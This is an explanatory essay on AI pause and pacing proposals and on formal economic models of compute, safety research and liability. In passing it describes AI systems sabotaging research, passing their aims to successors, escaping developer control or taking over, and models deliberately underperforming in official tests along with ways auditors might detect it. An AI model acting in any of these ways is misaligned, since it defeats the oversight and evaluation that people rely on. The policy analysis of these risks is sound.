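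Defenders of a pause reply that in several heavily regulated fields, leading research did not move to laxer countries. Their main example is nuclear power. American utilities began almost no new reactors for about 35 years after 1978 because regulation made them uneconomical. Other countries kept building reactors, but mostly with designs from before 1970. Even China's experimental molten salt reactor follows an American experiment of the 1960s. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Russia and China relaxed their rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was still in the West. Rules against genetically modifying people have also remained effective. When a scientist in China did it, the authorities arrested him.

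Successful research depends on a cluster of skilled people, investors, suppliers and reliable laws, which takes a long time to build. When regulation damages a cluster, the field often slows down instead of moving elsewhere. AI research has such clusters too, and its dependence on a few chip makers should make it harder to move than most research.

In other ways these cases are poor guides to AI. Countries that kept building old reactor designs did not endanger anyone by failing to invent new ones, but a country that kept enlarging AI models with existing methods might reach a dangerous capability without inventing anything. Laxer countries produced worse vaccines, but they produced them first, and a rival's AI could likewise be second-rate and still be dangerous. The arrest in China depended on a taboo that Chinese officials shared, and no comparable taboo exists against training a larger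 model. AI also promises more money and military power than any of these technologies, and anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it.

Countries can also break treaties, as the Soviet Union did when it signed an agreement not to develop biological weapons and kept developing them. Together, the cases make it unlikely that the American AI industry would simply rebuild itself in another country, but they are much weaker evidence that a rival already close to the frontier would stop.

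### The pause that politics would produce

Leicht's main objection is that advocates would not get the pause they designed. He wrote after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop data centre construction. Any majority for such a bill, he argues, would have to include people whose main concerns are jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies. These groups have more voters and bigger lobbies than people worried about catastrophe, so their priorities would win any trade-off over the details. The resulting law might make AI products harder to release but leave companies' internal development alone, or stop construction at home without controlling exports. Politicians could also pass a national ban before an election, while a treaty would take years.

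Unlike the pause that Belrose criticised, a halt on data centres would restrict hardware but leave companies free to improve their methods. Less unused compute would therefore build up for a sudden jump in capabilities, at least within the United States. The halt would do less to protect safety research, since each company would still decide how to divide its existing chips between customers, capability and safety. It would also give investors a reason to build data centres abroad.

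*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replies that Leicht imagines a movement strong enough to make a pause popular but too weak to influence its terms. It predicts that American security officials would oppose a pause that applied only in the US, and that the president would veto it or negotiate an international one instead. A reader points out that the Sanders bill already includes export controls. Leicht responds that this scenario doesn't explain why officials powerful enough to delay a popular law for months or years wouldn't kill it. He has also said that export controls don't stop supply chains from moving over time. Both sides have little evidence for how American politics would work under such unusual pressure, but Leicht's prediction requires fewer things to happen.

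Karnofsky took a similar worry seriously without rejecting every imperfect pause. In 2023 he would have had the whole world pause if he could, but he was unsure about a partial pause. He thought an American law against training runs larger than the current frontier would probably be good if it had broad public support and was meant to last until scientists could put limits on the risk, even if enforcement was weak at first, other countries had not joined, and chips and algorithms kept improving. But he thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next administration was likely to reverse it. Neither pause would restrict hardware or algorithms, but the law seemed better to him because it would show other countries that the United States took the danger seriously, which might lead to stronger enforcement and more protective work. He had little confidence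 in either judgement.

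## The case for selective rules

Supporters of selective rules accept that some AI research may have to slow down, but want to choose which research. A coarse rule leaves more safety knowledge in place when dangerous capabilities arrive only if it happens to slow capability research more than safety research. A selective rule is meant to produce that difference by identifying dangerous work and moving people and compute from it to protective work, but it requires officials to know far more about what companies are doing.

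### Moving resources at a threshold

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, responded in August with a proposal for what pacing should mean. IFP thinks full automation may be close but considers the resulting dangers much less certain. It wants the government to prepare anyway, partly because voters' fear might otherwise lead to a badly designed law. Its example of such a law is the proposed ban on new data centres, which would slow AI research but also deny people the compute to solve other problems.

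Under IFP's proposal, experts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff from that research to wider use of AI, such as serving customers and building new applications, or to work that makes further automation safer. This safety work includes building society's resilience to harms such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and engineered diseases. AI capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

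Thresholds have a political advantage because people who doubt that automation will speed up AI research much can agree to a rule they expect never to apply.

How much such a rule helps depends on where the freed resources go. In the running example, suppose the threshold is at 80 units of capability research, when 32 units of safety research are done, and the rule then cuts capability research from 10 units a year to 7. If the freed resources go to serving customers, about 43 units of safety research are done by the time the dangerous capability arrives, compared with 40 without a rule. If they go to safety research and are equally productive there, the total is about 52. IFP would accept either use, but a company would usually prefer serving customers because it brings in revenue. Incentives that favoured safety research would therefore make the rule much more protective.

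IFP wants any policy adopted in the near term to meet five criteria:

- It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated AI research turns out not to be dangerous.
- It does not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
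- It does not create a regulatory system that people are likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

The fourth criterion addresses the problem that careful companies obey rules before others do. The second criterion conflicts in spirit with most of the AI Futures Project's emergency pause but wouldn't actually rule it out, since the pause would shift all compute towards serving customers.

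IFP doesn't think the automation of AI research justifies moving resources yet. For now it wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, to write guidelines on risk thresholds, the human oversight that automated research needs, and the division of resources between capability and safety. The guidelines would also explain how to move researchers and compute without ruining the companies. Crossing a threshold would lead officials only to consider such a move.

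One objection is that officials lack the information to set a threshold or to notice when a company crosses it. California and New York require frontier companies to publish their safety frameworks, but IFP points out that neither state's law would have made OpenAI disclose the Hugging Face incident. Measurements of progress also conflict. Anthropic's tests suggested that its Mythos models had put AI capabilities on a steeper trend, while the research group Epoch AI found no recent acceleration as of August 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that in November the testing organisation METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A threshold based on the speed of progress could trigger action under one of these measures but not another.

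IFP's remedy is to give CAISI 184 staff, at least $84 million a year and the power to place people inside the companies. It also wants companies to publish how they divide their compute and how much research they delegate to AI, but would leave this voluntary and reserve legal duties for matters such as risk management and serious incidents. Voluntary disclosure is a weakness in the plan, because a company approaching a threshold has a good reason not to publish the figures that would show this. Officials would then depend heavily on the CAISI staff inside the companies.

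### Older models for AI research

The AI Futures Project suggests a more specific rule. Companies could use AI to conduct or assist AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. They could still train new models and sell them to customers.

A fixed age limit slows research more when AI is improving quickly. If models became twice as useful for research every 18 months, a nine-month-old model would be about 70 percent as useful as the newest one. If they became twice as useful every three months, a nine-month-old model would be only an eighth as useful. The rule would therefore have little effect if AI research never accelerated, so people who expect no acceleration may find it acceptable.

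The project sees two other benefits. The rule would postpone the time when an AI system inside a company could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. It would also probably let the public use a model before the company used it to build the next one, which would give society more time to respond.

Whether the rule protects safety research depends on an exemption. The project would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research so that they could use the newest models. In an invented example, the newest model triples the pace of any research that uses it, and a nine-month-old model doubles that pace. The starting rates are again 10 units of capability research and 4 of safety research a year.

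| Models that companies may use | Years to arrival | Safety units on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Newest for all research | 3.3 | 40 |
| Nine months old for all research | 5 | 40 |
| Nine months old for capability, newest for safety | 5 | 60 |
| Same rule, but a quarter of capability research passes as safety | 4.4 | 53 |

Without the carve-out, the rule buys time but no extra safety research. With it, the world is half as well prepared again.

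The last row shows the effect of relabelling. A company that wants its best model to work on capabilities has an incentive to call the project safety research, and regulators, who know less than the company, would struggle to prove otherwise. The AI Futures Project would therefore drop the carve-out if it proved too complicated or too easy to abuse. Another option is to allow safety research only on compute set aside for published work. A company that used that compute for capability research would have to share the results with its competitors.

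Some relabelling is tolerable in this example, because the carve-out still delivers two thirds of its benefit when a quarter of capability research escapes the rule. If all of it escaped, safety on arrival would return to 40 units, the same as with no rule, though the world would have lost the delay. The greater danger is that companies that label their work honestly would fall behind those that don't.

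### A ceiling on risk

The AI Futures Project's ideal rule would restrict danger directly, whereas age limits and compute shares restrict things that contribute to it. Independent assessors would have the same access to a company's systems as its employees, and would estimate the existential risk from its operations over a coming period. The government would average their estimates, keeping each assessor's weight the same across companies, and require each company to stay below a ceiling such as 1 percent a month.

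That figure comes from an example in which AI at full speed takes a year and a half to go from automating all programming to outperforming top human experts at almost every mental task. The project supposes a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that case, and that good regulation could reduce it to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, this is roughly 1 percent per company per month. By comparison, American aviation regulators allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

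A monthly ceiling on each company's risk doesn't limit the total risk. If three companies each ran an independent 1 percent risk every month for 18 months, the total risk would be about 42 percent. If regulation stretched development to 30 months, the same ceiling would allow about 60 percent. The government would have to lower the ceiling as development slowed, or the extra months could increase the total risk.

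The project prefers a risk ceiling to a constant share of compute because a constant share adds most of the extra time early, when AI systems are weaker and extra time is less valuable. Suppose that, without regulation, AI systems would spend a year at a moderately dangerous level and only two months at a very dangerous one, because by then they would be doing most of the research. A limit on compute that made everything take three times as long would add two years at the lower level and four months at the higher one. The nine-month rule has the same fault to a lesser degree. Under a risk ceiling, companies could move quickly while the risk was low and would have to slow down as it rose.

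A risk ceiling also gives companies a reason to take precautions other than slowing down. If a company caught a model trying to pass its own aims on to its successor, a compute limit would only make the company continue more slowly. Under a risk ceiling, it might have to withdraw the model until it had a remedy that brought the risk back below the limit. Companies might also agree to use a safer AI design that was only a tenth as efficient, because this would lower every company's assessed risk.

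But the outcome depends entirely on the assessors' judgement. If the ceiling were 1 percent, an estimate of 1.2 percent could stop a company's work and an estimate of 0.8 percent would allow it, and there is no record of past AI takeovers to check either estimate against. A government could choose assessors who would be hard on a company it disliked, and companies would press assessors to find little risk. Either abuse would be harder to prove than a breach of a compute limit. The project fears that a badly run ceiling would also displace cruder rules that are harder to cheat.

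The ceiling could also leave companies with too little safety knowledge when a dangerous capability arrives, because a company might stay under it through close monitoring and tight security without learning how to align much stronger models. The project admits that its scheme may not sufficiently reward this long-term research. Requiring companies to devote a minimum share of compute to safety research, alongside the ceiling, would help fill this gap.

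### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes five principles for legislation. Amodei (2026) calls a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he thinks companies must slow down enough to proceed safely. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes what the principles would require of frontier companies, the only ones the law would cover.

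| Principle | Proposed legal requirement |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess each new frontier model when training or internal use begins, as well as at release, and report serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Accept tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with regulators able to block release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, as in bank supervision |
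| Speed limit on self-improvement | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance its successors, except for safety work |
| Pacing | Do not train or deploy models above certain capability levels without matching gains in safety |

The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. For the last principle, Amodei considered limits on compute but prefers capability thresholds, and would let an agency such as CAISI set them. He doesn't specify what the thresholds should be.

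Anthropic's own commitments are much more modest, and Amodei calls them experiments. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security staff may use it. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators and has delayed training its next model. None of this binds other companies, and Anthropic could reverse it.

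The waiting period resembles the nine-month rule but is far shorter. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because research continues using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but this rule would provide far less time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that just six more generations of models might be enough to reach extreme capability. Six 14-day waits would add only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

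A short wait may still help safety researchers, who would have the newest model to themselves for two or three months at a time. They could look for faults before anyone used it to develop the next model. That advantage depends on the exemption for safety work, which requires the same hard judgement about what counts as safety work.

Thresholds for the fifth principle also need an agreed measure of capability. OpenAI's leaders, who published a proposal for tiered limits on the same day, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that companies calculate it differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. A company might also deliberately make its models underperform when officials test them. The AI Futures Project thinks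 auditors could probably detect this, for example by training a model further on the tested task to see whether hidden ability appears.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports much of the outline but doubts that the first two principles have enough force. A company could write a risk report that meets the legal requirements but reveals little. He notes that Anthropic already maintains one framework for California's law and another for its own use. He also thinks companies are withholding some of the access they promised to embedded evaluators, because they want to protect trade secrets. This makes the information problem harder to solve, since the evaluators were supposed to supply what published reports left out.

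Amodei has responded to the shortage of information by advocating regulation in stages. In a June 2026 essay, he explained that Anthropic had first supported transparency laws so that the evidence they produced could help legislators target the most worrying risks precisely. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules. However, an agency can have clear evidence that a danger exists without knowing where to set a threshold.

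### Who would write the rules

Selective rules leave more decisions to officials, and companies can try to influence those decisions. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who could shut it down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also reports his prediction that the leading companies, which can afford large legal teams, would write the rules and keep newcomers out. Amodei's outline would let regulators block a model only under a defined procedure, which offers some protection against arbitrary decisions but less against a threshold that somebody chose with one company in mind.

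This is the fear of regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading companies shape its regulation to suit themselves. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in 2025, claiming that the company was using fear to win rules in its own interest. Critics gained another argument in October 2026, when somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. One of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise the draft, including its provision on whether federal rules would override state laws. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, also claims that the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants to empower belong to a network with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Those ties need independent confirmation, but either way a law could bar evaluators from taking money from the companies they evaluate.

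The economist Alex Tabarrok replied, in UA.News's account, that capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas people are arguing about AI regulation in public and many of them distrust the industry. The leaked bill weakens this reply, because Anthropic had been promoting the bill before the public could read it. Amodei's published outline is a better defence. It would exempt smaller companies, let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and leave companies liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they obeyed the rules. A company that wanted only to protect itself would have little reason to ask for the last two provisions.

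The exemption for smaller companies doesn't fully answer Le Pogam's objection, since a new competitor would lose the exemption on reaching the frontier. But a company that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford lawyers. It is more vulnerable to delay than to legal costs, for example if an agency takes six months to approve its first frontier model and two weeks to approve an established company's tenth.

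A rule can also benefit Anthropic and still slow dangerous work more than safety research. Regulatory capture would weaken that effect most if companies influenced the rule's definitions. If the leading companies persuaded an agency to count their ordinary product work as safety research, they could use their newest models for that work and count it toward any safety quota, while independent safety groups whose work did not fit the definition would have to wait.

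## What formal models say about uniform and selective rules

Each of the three views includes a guess about how companies would respond to a rule. Economists and computer scientists have tried to replace these guesses with models in which companies choose how much to spend on safety while a regulator changes the prices or limits they face. Nobody has fitted these models to data on AI safety research, so their numbers are only illustrations. The models are still useful because they reduce the effect of a rule to a few quantities that people can debate or try to measure.

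### A higher price for all compute

One of the simplest coarse rules makes compute more expensive for everyone, whatever they use it for. A tax would do this, as would a licence whose cost rose with the size of the project. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model this case in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, where companies race to develop a powerful AI system. Each buys compute and divides it between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt every company.

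Two equations describe what a company gets for its compute. If it spends *x* on performance and *y* on safety, then

*p* = *B* × *x*^β

*s* = *A* × *y*^α / *p*^θ

Here *p* is the system's performance, and *s* is the odds that the company does not cause a disaster, so *s* = 3 means a 75 percent chance of avoiding one. The constants *A* and *B* measure how productive the company is. The exponent β measures how strongly performance responds to compute. If β is 0.5, a company needs four times the compute to double its performance. The exponent α measures the same thing for safety.

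The last exponent, θ, measures the safety tax, or how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the company spends more on safety. If θ is zero, performance makes no difference to safety. θ could be negative in markets where only safe products perform well, such as self-driving cars.

Jensen and colleagues find that when the companies are identical, a higher price for compute makes a safe outcome likelier exactly when θ is greater than α/β. To see why, put the equation for *p* into the equation for *s*:

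*s* = (*A*/*B*^θ) × *y*^α / *x*^(βθ)

If the higher price leads a company to multiply both *x* and *y* by some fraction *c*, the odds of safety change by a factor of *c*^(α − βθ). Because *c* is less than 1, the odds improve only if the exponent is negative, so θ must be greater than α/β. The company does less safety work, but its system is also weaker and so easier to make safe, and the price rise helps if the second effect outweighs the first.

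If α and β are both 0.5, θ has to be above 1. The table shows what happens when a rule halves both kinds of compute, and what the same equations imply for a selective rule that halves only the compute used for performance.

| Compute that the rule halves | Performance | Odds of safety if θ = 0.5 | Odds of safety if θ = 1 | Odds of safety if θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | −29% | −16% | No change | +19% |
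| Performance compute only | −29% | +19% | +41% | +68% |

Suppose either of two companies could cause a disaster, and each starts with a 50 percent chance of being safe. The chance that neither causes one is then 25 percent. Halving both kinds of compute raises that chance to about 30 percent if θ is 1.5 and lowers it to about 21 percent if θ is 0.5.

In every column, the selective rule leaves the odds of safety about 41 percent higher than the coarse rule does, because its advantage depends on α and not on θ. If α were 0.1 instead of 0.5, that advantage would shrink to about 7 percent, and the coarse rule would help whenever θ exceeded 0.2. Supporters and critics of coarse rules are in effect disagreeing about α. If supporters are right that safety research needs little compute, α is low, so a coarse rule does little damage to safety and a selective one adds little. If critics are right,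 α is high, so a coarse rule is riskier and a selective one more valuable.

These calculations hold the split between safety and performance fixed. Real companies would probably change it, so Jensen and colleagues let the companies in their model choose the split, and searched by computer for a set of choices that no company would want to change on its own. The α/β threshold held for all the values they tested, though they did not prove it mathematically. They assume that no company enters or leaves the race. A price rise could have a different effect if it drove out smaller companies or cost some companies more than others.

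Nobody has measured θ. Jensen and colleagues cite experiments on how performance grows with compute, and a few on how safety does, which give some idea of β and α. To estimate θ, researchers would have to spend the same effort on making weaker and stronger systems safe, then compare the results using a measure of safety that means the same thing for both.

The model also leaves out time. A higher price means that a weaker system wins the race, and the model ends there. In the running example, a company that slows down still reaches the dangerous level eventually, and cutting capability and safety research by the same proportion doesn't change how safe its system is at that point. Similarly, if companies respond to the higher price by taking longer to buy the same amount of compute, they end up with the same performance and the same odds of safety. A high price therefore helps only as long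 as companies don't go on to build the stronger system.

### Different prices for different companies

A government could instead favour particular companies, for example by subsidising compute for one it trusts. This is selective between companies but not between kinds of work, because the company can use the subsidised compute for safety or capabilities research.

A large enough subsidy to one company makes disaster as unlikely as the government wants. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it can stop worrying about performance and spend its cheap compute on safety. But this depends on the prize for winning being fixed. A company that wanted a better system for its own sake, or wanted it sooner, might keep prioritizing performance even without competitors. A smaller subsidy can reduce safety, because rivals still compete and the favoured company has more compute to spend on performance.

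Subsidising the more careful company can also be the wrong choice. In one example, one of two companies thinks a disaster would be twice as bad as the other does, and the government can halve the price of compute for either. Subsidising the less worried company produced more safety at every value of θ. A subsidy for the careful company leads its rival to cut corners on safety to keep up, while a subsidy for the rival eases that pressure, and the careful company is less willing to cut corners anyway. With other values for productivity, subsidising the careful company was better when θ was high.

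The result changes if being careful means believing that safety is hard to achieve. When only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidize the company that believes this, provided that its rival thinks safety is far easier. If their beliefs differ only slightly, the subsidy may do harm. An exemption from a costly rule works much like a subsidy, so a regulator who exempts companies with good safety records could make the others more reckless.

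### A standard on one layer or on both

For many AI products, one company makes a general-purpose model and another adapts it for a particular use, such as screening medical patients. Regulators sometimes prefer to set rules for the use rather than the underlying model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that this can make the product less safe.

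In the simplest version of the model, the maker first brings the technology to some level of safety, and the adapter can then raise that level further. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Each company pays for its own safety work, and the cost grows with the square of the improvement it makes. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for the maker, for the finished product, or for both.

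Laufer and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which revenue equals the final safety level and both companies face the same costs. The table shows the results when the companies split the revenue equally.

| Standard | Safety of the maker's model | Safety of the finished product | Maker's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the adapter only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
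| 1 for the adapter only | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the maker and 1 for the adapter | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With no standard, each company raises safety by 0.25, and the finished product exceeds 0.49. Setting a standard of 0.49 still leads the maker to stop spending on safety, because it knows the adapter will have to reach 0.49 even if the maker does nothing. The maker still collects half the revenue, while the adapter makes all the safety improvements and barely breaks even.

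Any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect in the example, and the product ends up exactly at the standard. Near the bottom of that range, the standard cuts safety by about a quarter. With a standard below that range, the maker would lose more in revenue than it saved, so it does not change its behavior. A standard above 0.5 cannot backfire, because it requires more safety than the companies would have provided without it. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this kind where both companies get part of the revenue, some weak standard backfires.

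A strong standard on both companies raises safety and profits. Without one, each company wants the other to do more for safety, since both earn money from a safer product. They might both agree to do more, but once the maker has done its part, the adapter earns more by breaking the agreement. A standard prevents this by making the agreement binding. In this example, a strong standard on the adapter alone makes the product equally safe, but the maker takes all the profit.

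Laufer and colleagues also simulated almost 50,000 games in which companies invest in both performance and safety. Weak standards again backfired when they applied mainly to the adapter. When the standard covered only adapters, the maker invested only in performance. A law that regulated applications but not frontier developers could therefore reduce those developers' safety work without slowing their capability research, which is the worst combination for safety on arrival.

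Both results depend on customers paying for safety. This gives the maker a reason to do some safety work without a rule, which it can then cut when the adapter becomes responsible. It also allows a strict standard to raise profits. Customers will pay for a medical product that makes fewer mistakes, but they may not pay much to reduce the chance that an AI model escapes its developer's control. Where they pay nothing, the maker has no voluntary safety work to cut, and companies have no commercial reason to welcome a strict standard. The formal model also assumes that companies always obey the standard and that the maker has no competitors.

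### Who should give up compute for safety

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a rule that moves compute into safety research should take it from customers or from capability research. The paper is a preprint by a single economist, and its risk figures are assumptions.

Gan models one AI company whose compute doubles every six months. Without a rule, the company spends 50 percent of its compute on capability research, 5 percent on safety research and 45 percent on serving customers. As in the AI Futures Project's example for its risk ceiling, getting from automated programming to AI that beats top experts takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan also assumes that a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing, would lower the risk to 40 percent, and uses that figure to set how productive safety research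 is. Because the model assumes this benefit, it can't provide evidence that a pause works.

Safety research builds knowledge that reduces all later danger. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute and comes from, for example, studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, so tripling that share speeds up overall learning by a little over a third.

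A regulator tries to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible within two limits. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the company. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth.

| Rule | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Risk of catastrophe |
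|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers pay, constant shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Customers pay, shares change once | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Customers pay, shares change up to eleven times | 50% | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | The rest | 51.0% |

None of these rules slows capability research. They reduce the risk only by putting more compute into safety, and about a quarter of the best rule's benefit comes from doing so early. Knowledge gained at the start protects people for the whole period. Customers also lose less service when compute is taken from them early, because the company has less of it and its models are not as good. Changing the compute shares once, when the company is 30 percent of the way to the final level of capability, achieves most of the benefit of a more complicated schedule.

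The AI Futures Project, by contrast, expects extra time to be most useful late in the process. Gan's result favours early safety compute because Gan assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout and that its findings don't go out of date. Safety compute would still fall relative to customers' share unless the research became more than about three times as productive over the period. The case for early safety compute is also weaker if methods developed on early models stop working on later ones, as critics of a long pause fear.

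### When capability research should pay

Moving one percentage point of compute from capability research to safety also delays the end of the period by about three days, and safety researchers have learned more by the time each new capability arrives. If the starting point is the constant customer-funded rule, this move reduces accumulated danger by 25 percent more than taking the point from customers would.

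But the delay also hurts customers, who get better models later and wait longer for the compute that capability research will free up when it finishes. How much the second delay hurts them depends on how much of that compute they could use. Gan calculates that if customers could use more than 63.5 percent of the company's compute at the end of the period, the compute for extra safety research should come from their share. If they could use less, some should come from capability research too.

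If customers could use all the compute that safety research didn't need, or 95 percent, then for each unit of service they lose, taking compute from them would reduce accumulated danger by 0.084, and taking it from capability research would reduce it by 0.062. If customers could never use more than their original 45 percent, the figure for capability research would rise to 0.111. The best constant rule would then cut capability research to 40.7 percent of compute, and the risk would fall to 54.8 percent instead of 57.7 percent.

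Changes to Gan's other assumptions move the threshold a long way.

| Change to the baseline | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116.0% |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% |
| Customers may lose three times as much service | 106.5% |
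| Extra compute loses its value to customers faster | 239.9% |
| Extra compute loses its value to customers more slowly | 42.9% |
| The risk without a rule is 25% | 63.5% |

In the model, customers can never have more than 95 percent, because 5 percent goes to safety research. If the threshold is above 95 percent, capability research should therefore always contribute.

The share of compute that capability research starts with matters because returns diminish, so taking a percentage point from a large research budget slows progress less than taking it from a small one. If most safety learning needs only time, extra safety compute adds little and slowing down adds more, as in Koh and Sanguanmoo's learning by waiting. A larger sacrifice by customers raises the threshold because each unit of compute is worth more to them when they have less left. The assumed level of risk makes no difference,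 since it changes the danger from both choices in the same proportion. People who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is could therefore still agree about where safety compute should come from.

Capability research should always help fund extra safety research once its initial share passes about 64 percent. According to Gan, Anthropic's accounts show that at most 27 percent of its spending on compute in the first half of 2026 went to paying customers, which leaves at least 73 percent for everything else. Gan concludes that Anthropic should fund extra safety research by slowing its capability work. However, the 73 percent also covers free users, internal use and some safety research, so capability research's true share could be below 64 percent.

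Slowing capability research can also increase the danger. In Gan's baseline, half of the risk is step risk and half is state risk, which grows the longer people live with dangerous systems. If safety research had less than about a sixth of its assumed productivity, taking compute from capability research would reduce danger by less than taking it from customers. If nobody learned anything about safety, slowing capability research would increase the danger, because the world would spend longer at each dangerous level. A coarse rule that stopped safety research along with capability research could also increase the danger, unless people learned enough about safety just by waiting.

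Gan assumes that the danger ends when the company reaches the final level of capability, perhaps because AI still under human control can help align its successors. If the danger continued undiminished, the recommended fixed rule would leave the risk of catastrophe above 99 percent. The funding threshold would hardly change, so the conclusion about who should pay depends much less on this assumption than the risk figures do. The model also includes only one company, with no rivals that respond to its actions, and a regulator who can see exactly what each unit of compute is used for. Every rule in the model would be less effective if the company could pass off capability research as safety research.

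### Safety research that also advances capability

A regulator may have to set the shares before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan tests this case with 13 versions of the formal model, which differ in how productive safety research is, whether its findings still apply to stronger AI models, whether it advances capability, and whether danger continues afterwards. The regulator must choose one set of constant shares for all 13 versions.

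In the ten versions without capability spillovers, not knowing which version is true adds very little risk. With the usual limit on lost services, the risk is at most 0.15 percentage points higher than if the regulator had known and had chosen the best constant shares for that version. More productive safety research makes every rule work better, but it hardly changes which rule is best.

Spillovers make a much larger difference. In the versions that include them, each unit of safety compute advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research would, the same ratio that the AI Futures Project assumes. The loss from not knowing then rises to up to 5.9 percentage points.

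Most of the loss comes from the regulator moving too little compute into safety. Because safety research also improves the company's models, customers lose less service than the regulator expected, and the regulator could have moved much more compute before reaching the limit. Spillovers also bring the danger closer, but in the case where customers can use all the released compute, this raises the risk under the fixed rule only from 58.1 to 58.7 percent.

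This result depends on the regulator holding back because of lost service. A regulator more worried about how soon dangerous capabilities arrive would have a stronger reason to dislike spillovers. The result also depends on the spillovers being modest, at a fifth. If safety research advanced capability almost as fast as capability research does, there would be little reason to favour it.

### Liability instead of advance restrictions

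Taxes, standards and compute shares apply before anyone knows how much harm a technology will do. Liability makes companies pay for harm once it has happened. Joshua Gans's working paper *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024, revised January 2025) compares the two approaches. The debate about AI prompted the paper, but its model covers any general-purpose technology that researchers can develop in two competing ways.

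Either version of the technology may prove harmful, and people can find out only by using it. Researchers then decide which version to improve next. Without regulation, neither researchers nor the companies that use the technology consider harm to others. Gans finds that liability works better than restrictions imposed in advance in many scenarios.

Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 and has a 30 percent chance of causing harm of 14. The expected harm is 4.2, so using it is worth 5.8 on average. A ban gives up that value and prevents anyone from finding out whether the technology is harmful. A company liable for any harm would use the technology but stop if the harm appeared, because it would then owe 14 for a benefit of 10. Liability makes companies weigh possible as well as certain harm and adjust their decisions as the evidence changes, without an official having to classify the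 technology in advance.

Gans also finds that moving research away from a harmful technology is not always best. Suppose the harm of 14 has appeared, but one more advance would raise the benefit to 20, making the technology worth 6 overall. An advance in the untested alternative would bring a benefit of 10, with some chance of the same harm. If that chance is above 29 percent, the alternative is worth less than 6 on average, and more research should go into the technology already known to be harmful. This challenges differential technological development, which would normally delay that technology. But the example works only because the harm stays the same size while the benefit grows, and people who fear advanced AI expect the harm to grow with capability.

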